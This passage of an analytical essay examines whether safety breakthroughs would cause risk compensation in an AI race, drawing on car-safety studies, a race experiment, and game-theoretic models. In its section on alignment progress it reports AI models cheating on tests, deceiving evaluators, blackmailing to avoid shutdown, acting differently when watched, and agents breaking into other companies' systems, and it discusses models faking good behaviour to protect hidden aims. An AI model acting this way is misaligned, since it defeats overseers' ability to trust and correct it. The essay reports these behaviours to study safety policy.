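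The two models probably give different results about reversals because one involves large jumps. A state with only two versions to choose from may switch to a much riskier one after a tiny safety improvement, while a company that can adjust performance gradually will usually make a small change. AI involves both kinds of choice, since developers can adjust the number of weeks they spend testing a model, but ending a pause is a jump. The two-actor game is an extreme case because the states can only pause or race, and the pause ends once the danger falls below 18.75%.

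### What happened when cars became safer

Much of the evidence on the size of the offset comes from road safety. In the mid to late 1960s, the American government required new cars to have safety features including seat belts for all occupants, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels (Econlib, *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*). In *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) argued that these rules made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risk.

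Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, explained the method four decades later in an interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong). A research assistant estimated how many people would have died without the rules, compared this with the number who did die, and found no benefit. Further work suggested that the rules had caused more accidents. Each accident tended to do less harm, and the number of drivers killed stayed the same, so the offset was 100%.

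Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, describes the claim differently: people inside cars became safer, but extra deaths among pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists cancelled the benefit. The difference matters for AI because premise 1 of the argument is about a disaster that would hit the racer itself, and a driver who puts only pedestrians in greater danger has less reason to slow down.

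Robertson rejected Peltzman's conclusion and argued that data missing from the study showed that the standards had saved lives. Later studies mostly found smaller offsets than Peltzman had. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that drivers took some extra risk, but that the engineering gains were much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) applied Peltzman's basic model to a richer set of data and found little or no offset. In the interview, Peltzman called the 1975 study "a primitive piece of work", but said that critics accepted the basic theory and disagreed about the size of the response in particular cases.

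Mandatory seat belt laws provide another test. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on belt use from every American jurisdiction. They found that wearing belts reduced total traffic deaths, though by much less than the government's road safety agency had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive more dangerously. A 2023 reassessment by Anderson and colleagues supported their findings on deaths. According to the entry on Cohen and Einav's paper in FORRT's catalogue of replications, the reassessment linked stricter laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, to 5–9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles.

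That figure is much smaller than the 45% cut in the risk of death that seat belts produce in crash tests. The difference does not measure risk compensation, because a law only changes the behaviour of people who were not already wearing a belt. Suppose belts cut the risk by 45%, half of all drivers wear one, and a law raises that share to 60%. Deaths would then fall by about 6% even if nobody drove differently.

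Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, think much of the research on car safety is unreliable. Nobody in a crash test is afraid of dying, so the test cannot show how belts affect the way people drive. Police reports cover only journeys that ended in a crash, so they leave out crashes that careful drivers avoided. Careful people are also more likely to wear belts, so a simple comparison mixes the effect of belts with the effect of careful driving. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by studying whole states, but they can then answer fewer questions. Maheshri and Winston also cite their 2006 study with Fred Mannering, which found that riskier driving appeared to offset the benefits of early airbags and antilock brakes.

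The offset therefore seems to vary by device, possibly because drivers notice some devices more than others. Antilock brakes change how a car handles whenever the driver brakes hard on a wet road, while a padded instrument panel makes no difference until a crash. For seat belts, the evidence favours an offset well below 100%.

### Racing drivers and mine owners

Formula One drivers are a better comparison for rivals in an AI race than ordinary drivers, who rarely gain much by overtaking one another. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer, and that, on average, the safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged. The response was stronger when the analysis covered only changes in a driver's chance of dying once an accident had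 happened.

This is an offset of about 100%, in a setting where taking a corner faster can win a race. It fits the idea that competition makes risk compensation worse. But professional racing drivers may be unusually willing to take risks, and the estimate covers only about a decade of one sport. Even here, the safety changes did not raise the number of casualties.

The miners' safety lamp is an older case, in which businesses made the important decisions. In 1815 Humphry Davy designed a lamp with wire gauze around the flame to keep it from igniting the methane in coal mines. A committee of the British Parliament reported in 1835 that accidents in the mines of Durham and Northumberland had killed more people in the 18 years after the lamp arrived than in the 18 years before. Mine owners had used the lamp to open gassy seams that were too dangerous to work by candlelight.

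The owners' choice resembles the jump in Stafford and colleagues' model, since a partly safe technology let people do something they had previously avoided. But the death toll does not prove that the lamp made mining more dangerous, because the two counties were also producing much more coal, and that alone could have raised the number of deaths. A fair comparison would use deaths per miner or per ton of coal, and would separate reckless use of the lamp from faults in the lamp itself.

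### An experiment with an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing with one other to develop a technology.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in the short term. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival got 2.4 points, and the rival got 0.6. Players got 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

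Choosing Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all of a player's earnings from the race. Only players who won or tied could suffer one. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

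Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a prediction that players would choose Safe more often with a 90% maximum than with a 60% maximum, but the average player chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. Players' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices in the race either.

The 10% group, which Fernández Domingos and Han added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from each of the other groups was statistically significant in direct comparisons, but not in an analysis of choices from the second round onwards that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitudes to risk. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group but only 23% of the 60% group, and they played at different times.

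Even if the whole difference was a response to lower risk, the extra risk-taking in the 10% group cancelled only about 3% of the safety gain. Based on the average share of Unsafe choices, a winner had roughly a 33% chance of a setback in the 60% group and a 6.4% chance in the 10% group. If players in the 10% group had chosen Unsafe only 56% of the time, their chance would have been 5.6%.

The rival's last move mattered more than the level of risk. In one version of the analysis, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. Fernández Domingos and Han describe this as their strongest finding, but it comes from an analysis they had not planned when they registered the study. In the planned analysis, the effect fell just short of statistical significance. If the effect is real, a small response to a safety breakthrough could spread, because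 one company that cut corners would lead its rivals to do the same.

There is weaker evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result was barely significant in one full version of the analysis and not significant in another, and a simpler version pointed weakly in the opposite direction. Stafford and colleagues' model does give a reason to expect laggards to be reckless, but only when enmity is high and the laggard has a decent chance of winning with its inferior technology, because a laggard with little chance waits instead.

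Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of their game with four simple strategies. With a 90% maximum risk, the only equilibrium is to start with Safe and then copy the rival's last move. With lower maximums, starting with Unsafe is the better strategy. So in theory, lower risk can end a stable pattern of restraint. The real players' behaviour changed much less than in the model, and the version of the model that best fitted their choices included a lot of random behaviour.

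The payoffs may help explain why players reacted so little. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and one player always chooses Unsafe while the other always chooses Safe. Without a setback, the Unsafe player wins with 121.6 points and the Safe player gets 5.4. A setback leaves the winner with nothing, which is only 5.4 points worse than losing. In Stafford and colleagues' terms, this is enmity of about 0.96. Players had little to lose by gambling, so it isn't surprising that many did, even when the risk was high.

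The players could not call off the race either. A player who chose Safe every time still moved towards the prize, and one of the two would usually win it. The experiment can therefore show how people behave once a race is on, but not whether they would break a pause.

### From drivers to rival states

None of these studies examined a government or company deciding whether to build superintelligence. The evidence about drivers applies best to a race that is already under way, where a breakthrough would change how carefully companies test their systems or how quickly they release them. Companies can adjust both gradually, as drivers adjust their speed. Some of the safety gain would probably disappear, but much of it could remain.

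Risk compensation might well cancel a larger share of the safety benefit in AI than on the roads. It usually reduces the benefits of devices such as seat belts and bicycle helmets without eliminating them. According to Modeling Cooperation, the key difference between AI and these devices is competition, and others are harm to outsiders and the absence of regulation. A driver who feels safer in a new car still has to obey speed limits and can lose their licence, but two rival superpowers have no authority above them to enforce such limits.

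We can learn much less from road studies about whether a pause would survive, because nobody in them had agreed to stay off the road until cars became safer. If a partial solution ended a real pause, as it can in the two-actor game, the offset would be above 100% even if the offset for seat belts were zero. The mine owners who opened dangerous seams are a closer parallel than drivers who go a little faster, although the mines' accident record is hard to interpret.

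States might also respond less than they do in the models, where each state knows exactly how dangerous its technology is and changes its behaviour as soon as it would benefit from doing so. Real governments have to persuade officials, generals and sometimes voters, and may hardly react to a modest improvement in safety. Players in the experiment barely responded to a large change in a risk shown on their screens. If governments respond as weakly, that would count against the argument's first premise.

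Drivers also have far more experience to learn from. They make many journeys, see accidents and have near misses, and researchers can count deaths before and after a new rule. A government deciding whether to build superintelligence would have no such record. Suppose its advisers believed that a new method had cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 2%, when it was really 10%. The government would act on the 2% estimate, and if that led it to end a pause, it would be taking a 10% risk that it had been avoiding.

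## When low risk makes racing the only stable outcome

The states in the two-actor game can only pause or race, and Stafford and colleagues treat the pace of research as fixed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let two firms choose their speed at every moment. They ask when firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without a government making them. They find that firms may be unable to keep to that pace if the risk of disaster is too low.

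### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia University, each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face a hazard, λ, of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Firms that pace move at speed g and stay at the threshold, while firms that race pull away from it at speed 1 − g.

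A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's capability at a smaller rate β. With α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that adds a tenth of a unit of capability raises its own profit by 22% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. If both firms add a tenth, each earns about 10% more.

Profits therefore grow at a rate of α − β when both firms race and g(α − β) when both pace. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth, and the price is the hazard λ. If the extra growth exceeds the hazard, each firm does better by racing and pacing collapses. This comparison gives the lower of the two cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem:

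- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

The upper cutoff comes from the choice facing a firm whose rival is behind but will race whatever happens. If the leader slows from full speed to g, it gives up (1 − g)α in profit growth and avoids the hazard λ until the rival catches up. When λ is greater than (1 − g)α, the leader does better by slowing down even if the rival never slows, so racing under all circumstances is no longer a stable plan. If the danger grows with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

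Suppose that α = 2, β = 1, the hazard is constant and firms discount future profits at a rate of r = 3. The theorem then gives these results:

| Hazard above the threshold | Slow safety progress (g = 0.5, cutoffs 0.5 and 1.0) | Fast safety progress (g = 0.9, cutoffs 0.1 and 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Racing or pacing | Pacing only |
| 0.3 | Racing only | Pacing only |
| 0.05 | Racing only | Racing only |

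With slow safety progress and a hazard of 0.8, the firms can pace and face no danger. If a breakthrough cuts the hazard to 0.3, pacing is no longer stable. Racing at that hazard brings a 26% chance of disaster in the first unit of time and a 95% chance within ten. If the firms had already been racing, the same breakthrough would have helped them, because racing at a hazard of 0.8 brings a 55% chance of disaster in the first unit of time.

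After the breakthrough, both firms would rather race together than pace together. Relative to a firm's current profit, pacing together is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)), or 0.40. Racing together is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ), which is 0.36 at the original hazard of 0.8 and 0.43 once the breakthrough lowers it to 0.3. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would sign an enforceable agreement to stop, but these firms would refuse one, so any pressure to slow down would have to come from outside. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calls such a game Deadlock and finds that it can arise at very low risk if the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing.

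Threats to race fail for the same reason. Fudenberg and Koh show that at hazards up to the upper cutoff, two firms can keep pacing if each will race forever once the other speeds up, but only while pacing is worth at least as much as racing. At a hazard of 0.3, both firms prefer to race, so the threat deters neither.

With these numbers, the paper proves that permanent pacing fails, but not that full-speed racing is the only possible replacement. The proof of that stronger claim requires r + λ above 5, and here it is 3.3.

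Two leading executives have talked as if the risk were high enough for pacing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. If they meant it, they were describing a stag hunt, and a large enough fall in the risk could change their answers.

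### Three kinds of breakthrough

In this model, a safety breakthrough could change the hazard above the threshold, the speed at which the threshold rises, or its present height. Fudenberg and Koh analyse the first two changes. The effect of a sudden change in height is an inference from their formulas.

A better way of containing AI systems is the kind of breakthrough that favours racing, because it might lower the hazard without bringing a model below the threshold. A company could run a model it did not fully understand and catch most of the model's attempts to escape, so running it would be less likely to end in disaster.

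*Racing to Ruin* reaches a similar conclusion under different assumptions. In its model, the danger comes from developing new capabilities, not from having them, and a firm that stops can never restart. Firms stop roughly where the proportional gain in profit from further progress equals the hazard. Suppose profit grows by a constant percentage with each unit of a firm's own capability, and the hazard rises in proportion to capability. If a breakthrough halves the hazard at every level, firms go twice as far before stopping, and the total hazard they face doubles. A 22% chance of disaster becomes 39%, although it would have fallen to 12% if they had stopped at the old point. A single firm without rivals would stop at the same place, so competition does not cause this increase.

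Automating alignment research might instead make the threshold rise faster, which favours pacing because a firm gives up less growth by staying level with safety. When g rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the worked example, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and pacing is again the only stable outcome at a hazard of 0.3. One discovery could easily both lower the hazard and raise g. If it cut the hazard from 0.8 to 0.3 but also raised g to 0.7 or more, the firms could go on pacing.

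However, faster safety progress does not always eliminate racing. Suppose the hazard is zero at the threshold and rises at a constant rate above it. A fast-rising threshold then makes racing safer, because firms going at full speed move ahead of it only slowly. Fudenberg and Koh find that in this case racing can remain an equilibrium however close g gets to 1. With α = 2, β = 1 and r = 3, this happens whenever the hazard rises by less than 4 per unit of capability.

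A breakthrough could also raise the threshold once without changing how fast it rises afterwards. For example, researchers might find a method that makes the next generation of models safe but does nothing for the generation after that. Firms that had been pacing would then be below the threshold and could race without danger until they reached it again. If the threshold jumps by 2 units and the firms close the gap at g = 0.5 units per unit of time, their sprint lasts 4 time units. Afterwards they go back to pacing. During the sprint, an outsider would see both firms at full speed and might conclude that restraint had collapsed, even though neither firm was taking any risk.

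The sprint is harmless only if the hazard beyond the threshold is still high enough to support pacing. If it is too low, the firms will keep racing past the threshold. Where both racing and pacing are equilibria, each firm must also trust the other to slow down at the threshold.

A jump in the threshold could even end a race. At g = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.8, two firms level with each other will wait for safety to catch up only if they are less than about 0.05 units above the threshold. Beyond that, they race forever, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth while their existing systems remained dangerous. A breakthrough that raised the threshold to their level would let them start pacing. If some unreleased models are already too unsafe to release, as staff at OpenAI and Anthropic fear, the leading companies could be in that position.

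### Hidden progress

The model so far assumes that each firm can see exactly how capable its rival is. Real companies can study each other's released products but know much less about the models their rivals use internally. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival learns of the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to bring in profit and create danger.

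A firm that breaks its promise to pace can race in secret for L units of time before its rival finds out, building up a lead of L(1 − g). The rival can then race as well, but it will never close the gap. A longer lag before detection means a bigger lead, and so a greater temptation to break the promise.

According to the formulas, when g = 0.5 and the hazard is 0.8, the firms can keep pacing if the lag is no longer than about 0.35 time units. If a breakthrough lowers the hazard to 0.6, that limit falls to about 0.09. Firms that could see each other's work would still be able to pace at 0.6, so a modest breakthrough might end restraint between secretive rivals but not between open ones. At a hazard of 1.0 or more, the firms can pace however long the lag is.

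Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, perhaps by hosting outside evaluators such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. Their assumption that a model is harmless until the firm deploys it is optimistic, because the OpenAI agents that broke into other companies' systems in July were still in testing.

More openness does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay, and it suspects the rival may be a type that never stops. If trust is low, the firms race until disaster strikes. If trust is middling, they may either stop at once or race to the end, and quicker detection can at first make things worse. Each firm is tempted to keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and quicker detection shortens that wait, which strengthens the temptation.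 Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is very fast.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies states that race to use a dangerous military technology. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that are far apart compete less, while those that are nearly level cut safety drastically to win. On balance, the risk is lower when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except when a small lead makes victory much more likely. A race for a decisive advantage from superintelligence would probably be one of those exceptions.

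### The prize and the shared danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, uses calendar time, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's time units do not correspond to months or years. Gan's paper covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs decides how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest.

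Safety knowledge builds up month by month and lowers the hazard at every later level of capability. A lab that moves slowly therefore knows more about safety when it reaches each new level, but it also spends more months running dangerous systems. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, and a disaster at any lab ruins all three labs.

When the labs race, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research. The takeoff period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, lowers that share to 0.06%. The takeoff period then lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. A rule that could delay arrival by at most 12 months would reduce the chance only to 47%.

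The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not findings of Gan's model. Gan sets the strength of the competition so that the labs choose to race at that speed, then uses the model to compare racing with a common rule and explain where the difference comes from.

Gan calculates how much one more month of delay must lower the hazard, summed over the takeoff period, before the labs will accept it. Under a common rule, they require a reduction of 0.0025, which reflects only their impatience for profits. A racing lab requires about 0.083, or 33 times as much. Impatience again accounts for 0.0025 of this. Another 0.005 comes from the risk that each lab imposes on the others, because a disaster would ruin three labs and each counts only its own loss. The remaining 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize.

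The two forces reinforce each other, so the share of the risk attributed to each depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove. If each lab instead counts the whole loss its own research might cause but still competes for the prize, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it by another 27 points. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the 69 points. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe, the contest's average share drops to 44%.

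That lower-risk case cannot show whether labs speed up when danger falls, because Gan readjusts the strength of the contest so that they still race at the same speed. A separate calculation in the appendix keeps the contest fixed and changes how much knowledge each month of safety research produces:

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe at the old speed | Computing power for capability research when labs race | Length of takeoff when labs race | Chance of catastrophe when labs race |
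|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times the baseline | 86% | 95% | 15 months | 89% |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 17 months | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 16 months | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 15 months | 44% |

As safety research becomes more productive, the labs speed up, which cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. This risk compensation is only partial, so total risk still falls. The labs speed up because another month of delay would remove less danger than before. They also speed up when safety research becomes less productive, since waiting then achieves little.

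The labs would also speed up under a common rule. If safety research became twice as productive, the best common rule would shorten the takeoff period from 69 months to about 40, and the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 5.8% to 3.5%. Faster development after a breakthrough therefore doesn't by itself show that rivalry has made the labs reckless.

Gan's result seems to conflict with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that faster safety progress favours pacing, but the two models treat safety differently. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm at the safety threshold is in no danger, and it gives up less by staying there when the threshold rises faster. In Gan's model, labs are never completely safe, and more knowledge only makes each level of capability less dangerous. Which model fits better depends on whether alignment researchers will be able to show that a system is safe, or only that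 it is safer than it would otherwise have been.

In the model, if one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Two labs would spend 11% on capability research, much less than three would, while four or five would spend 95%. The White House Accord leaves each lab free to choose its speed, so in the model it does not slow the race.

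Openness works much better here than in *Racing to Ruin*, but it is a different kind of openness, in which labs publish their capability research. If every lab published immediately, none could get ahead and each would share in all the danger it created, so all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. Real labs would probably publish late and withhold some results, and their findings would also reach foreign rivals.

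### Where safety comes from and who is racing

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the safety threshold rises regardless of what the firms do. Real AI companies do much of the research that would raise it, and a race can draw resources away from that work, as Katzke and Futerman point out. If the hazard is 0.3 and racing slows safety progress from g = 0.9 to g = 0.5, the firms would move from a situation where only pacing is stable to one where pacing is impossible, so a race could remove the conditions for stopping it.

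Gan fixes safety effort at 5% of computing power. When he raises it to 25% for every lab, the racing labs put everything else into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. A common rule with the same safety effort would lower it to 4%. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) let firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. In a large enough market, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, so a safety breakthrough would have little restraint left to remove.

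The players in both main models are firms that care about profit, and the most they can lose is their future profit. Executives might also fear lawsuits or their own deaths. If a disaster cost a firm its expected future profit plus another two thirds of that amount, a hazard of 0.3 would affect its decision as much as 0.5 does in the worked example, and pacing would again be possible. Fudenberg and Koh note that counting any of the losses to society would make pacing easier to support. The models therefore probably overstate the range of hazards in which only racing is stable for people who expect to die in the disaster, though the range may be about right for a company that considers only its share price.

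Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two states and challenges the idea that fear of disaster restrains states. A state that deploys AGI first pays a cost I and wins a prize V with probability π, and otherwise there is a global disaster. If the state waits, its rival deploys instead, with the same probability of a disaster that would hurt both states equally. The expected harm from disaster is therefore the same whether the state deploys or waits, so it doesn't affect the decision. When the loser gets nothing, a state deploys whenever V exceeds I/π, however terrible the disaster would be.

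The cancellation depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the first state waits. Fear can hold a state back only if its rival may slow down too, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Tan's model, as Tan acknowledges, describes a race already under way, so it contains no restraint that a breakthrough could remove. Better alignment would still bring deployment forward. If π rose from 50% to 80%, the minimum prize that justified going first would fall from 2 times the cost to 1.25 times. The state would deploy sooner because it was more likely to win something it could use, not because it was less afraid.

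In Katzke and Futerman's example, a state may race because it thinks its rival's AI would be more dangerous than its own. In Tan's model, this motive grows as the possible disaster gets worse. A government that kept its alignment breakthrough secret could therefore become more eager to race, while sharing the method would remove this motive.

Finally, everyone in these models knows how dangerous the technology is. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see exactly where the threshold lies, which no one can do for real AI systems. Suppose a breakthrough raises the threshold by 1 unit but both firms believe it has risen by 2. At g = 0.5 they sprint for 4 time units instead of 2, then slow down and pace 1 unit above the real threshold, believing they are safe. If the hazard there is 0.8, they face a 55% chance of disaster in each unit of time.

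## Who decides that alignment is solved

Premise 2 is that a safety breakthrough lowers the danger that actors perceive. Nobody can measure the actual danger directly, so a government or company has to rely on someone's judgement of whether a new method works. In the two-actor game, a pause holds only while both states believe that racing carries at least an 18.75% chance of disaster. They decide whether to race based on this belief, even though the actual risk they would face may be different.

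Suppose that the believed and true chances both start at 20%, and that researchers then announce a breakthrough:

| What the researchers have found | Chance of disaster that leaders believe in | True chance if the states race | Effect on the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete solution that leaders trust | 0% | 0% | Ends, with no risk of losing control |
| A complete solution that leaders doubt | 20% | 0% | Holds, though racing would not cause an accident |
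| A partial solution that leaders judge correctly | 10% | 10% | Ends, with a 10% risk |
| A method that only looks complete | 0% | 20% | Ends, with a 20% risk |
| A method that works but takes months to apply | 0% if racers apply it, 20% if they skip it | The same | Depends on whether racers would take the time |

Premise 2 fails if a solution is complete but leaders doubt it, because they stay afraid after the danger is gone. The formal models of risk compensation show that a partial solution can be worse than none even when everyone judges it correctly. The worst case is a method that only looks complete, because states then take the whole risk they had been avoiding. To tell such a method from a real solution, leaders would need tests that a dangerous system could not pass.

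### How close developers think they are

A few researchers inside the companies will do much of the judging. The AI Futures Project describes Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, as one of the key people who will decide whether the technical problems have been solved. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike concluded that alignment increasingly looked solvable but that nobody had solved it yet.

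The optimism came from an improvement during 2025. Early that year, several companies' models cheated on programming tests or deceived people in evaluations, and Leike was nervous enough to write an internal memo about it. By November, Anthropic's newest model did much better in automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third grades the result. Simple fixes worked well. To stop models from doing things like blackmailing people to avoid being shut down, Anthropic added training data made for that purpose, mostly by one researcher. The behaviour fell to almost zero in the audits and stayed there.

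But Leike calls this alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. Once a system is too capable for that, its developers will be trying to improve a score they can't fully check. Models may also behave better when they notice they are being tested. Anthropic found and removed training data that had made one model especially likely to notice, and Leike's best guess is that the effect explains only a minor part of the improvement.

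Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, made a similar distinction in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). Hubinger thought current models seemed pretty well aligned, but mainly because the hard problems had not arrived yet. The most worrying would come from training models on long projects, such as running a business for months. Because gathering money and influence helps with almost any such project, the training could produce a system with long-term aims of its own. That system would have a reason to behave well in tests so that its developers would leave those aims alone, and this would make a failed alignment method look complete. Early in 2024 Hubinger put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20–25%, and almost two years later still considered it the biggest concern.

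Leike and Hubinger both hope to hand much of the remaining work to AI. In Leike's version, people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence themselves. Hubinger supports the plan but thinks people must work on the hard parts too, partly because a race might leave the AI too little time. Boaz Barak of OpenAI was more doubtful in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), because he did not expect a clear interval between the arrival of AIs that are expert researchers and the arrival of the systems they were supposed to make safe.

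Opinions vary more widely across the field. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research. Dario Amodei, by contrast, has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. In January 2026 he wrote that the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

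None of the researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI said that alignment was solved, and they had little reason to say so during the rest of 2026. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessors on OpenAI's alignment tests, so the progress of 2025 did not continue in every new model.

If someone develops a method for aligning superintelligence, experts may still disagree about whether it works. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner guessed that the field would end up in a fairly ambiguous situation, and that the ambiguity could be fatal because someone would have to choose between gambling on deployment and blocking it. The opinion of whoever was most confident might then matter more than average opinion.

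### The most optimistic actor

Any one actor able to break a pause can end it. Suppose five companies could each restart the race, and restarting would be a mistake. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets it wrong is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). With ten companies, it would be 65%.

This is the unilateralist's curse, which can arise whenever one member of a group can act for all. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the chance that at least one of N actors wrongly goes ahead as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is each actor's chance of doing so. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but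 had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse arises even among people who care only about the common good, and rivals in an AI race would also have selfish reasons to believe good news about safety. One rival's mistake could be enough to bring in all the others. In the two-actor game, racing is the better reply to a rival who races, so a government that correctly put the danger at 20% would still follow one that wrongly put it at zero.

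Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Actors could pool their evidence, vote, or let one actor decide. That could be the tallest, for example, since any rule works if it chooses someone without regard to how optimistic they are. An actor that cannot consult the others can still allow for the curse by demanding stronger evidence before going ahead, because if it is the only one going ahead, it has probably made a mistake.

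How well these remedies work depends on whether the actors make separate mistakes or share the same one. For five actors with a 10% chance of error each, the chances of wrongly ending a pause are:

| How the group decides | Each actor's error is independent | All five make the same error |
|---|---|---|
| Any one actor can go ahead | 41% | 10% |
| One actor decides for all | 10% | 10% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 10% |
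| The group pools its evidence and acts on the average | 0.2% | 10% |

The figure of 0.2% assumes that the actors' errors follow a normal distribution, as they do in the paper's own examples.

Shared errors make an accidental restart less likely when any one actor can cause it, because five companies that rely on the same test have one chance to be fooled rather than five. But they make voting and consultation useless, since nobody is left to object. Real cases would fall between the columns. If a flawed test has a 5% chance of fooling everyone, and each company has a separate 5% chance of making its own mistake, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 26%. The chance that a majority does is about 5%, nearly all of it from the flawed test.

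AI companies may make the same mistakes because they use similar training methods, read the same research and hire from the same small group of experts. Handing alignment research to AI could make the problem worse. One reader of *Alignment is not solved* pointed out that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, while research by one model, or by a few closely related ones, could contain the same subtle misjudgement everywhere. Another reader, discussing the essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, noted that if most people take their opinion from one guru, their agreement is no better evidence than the guru's opinion alone.

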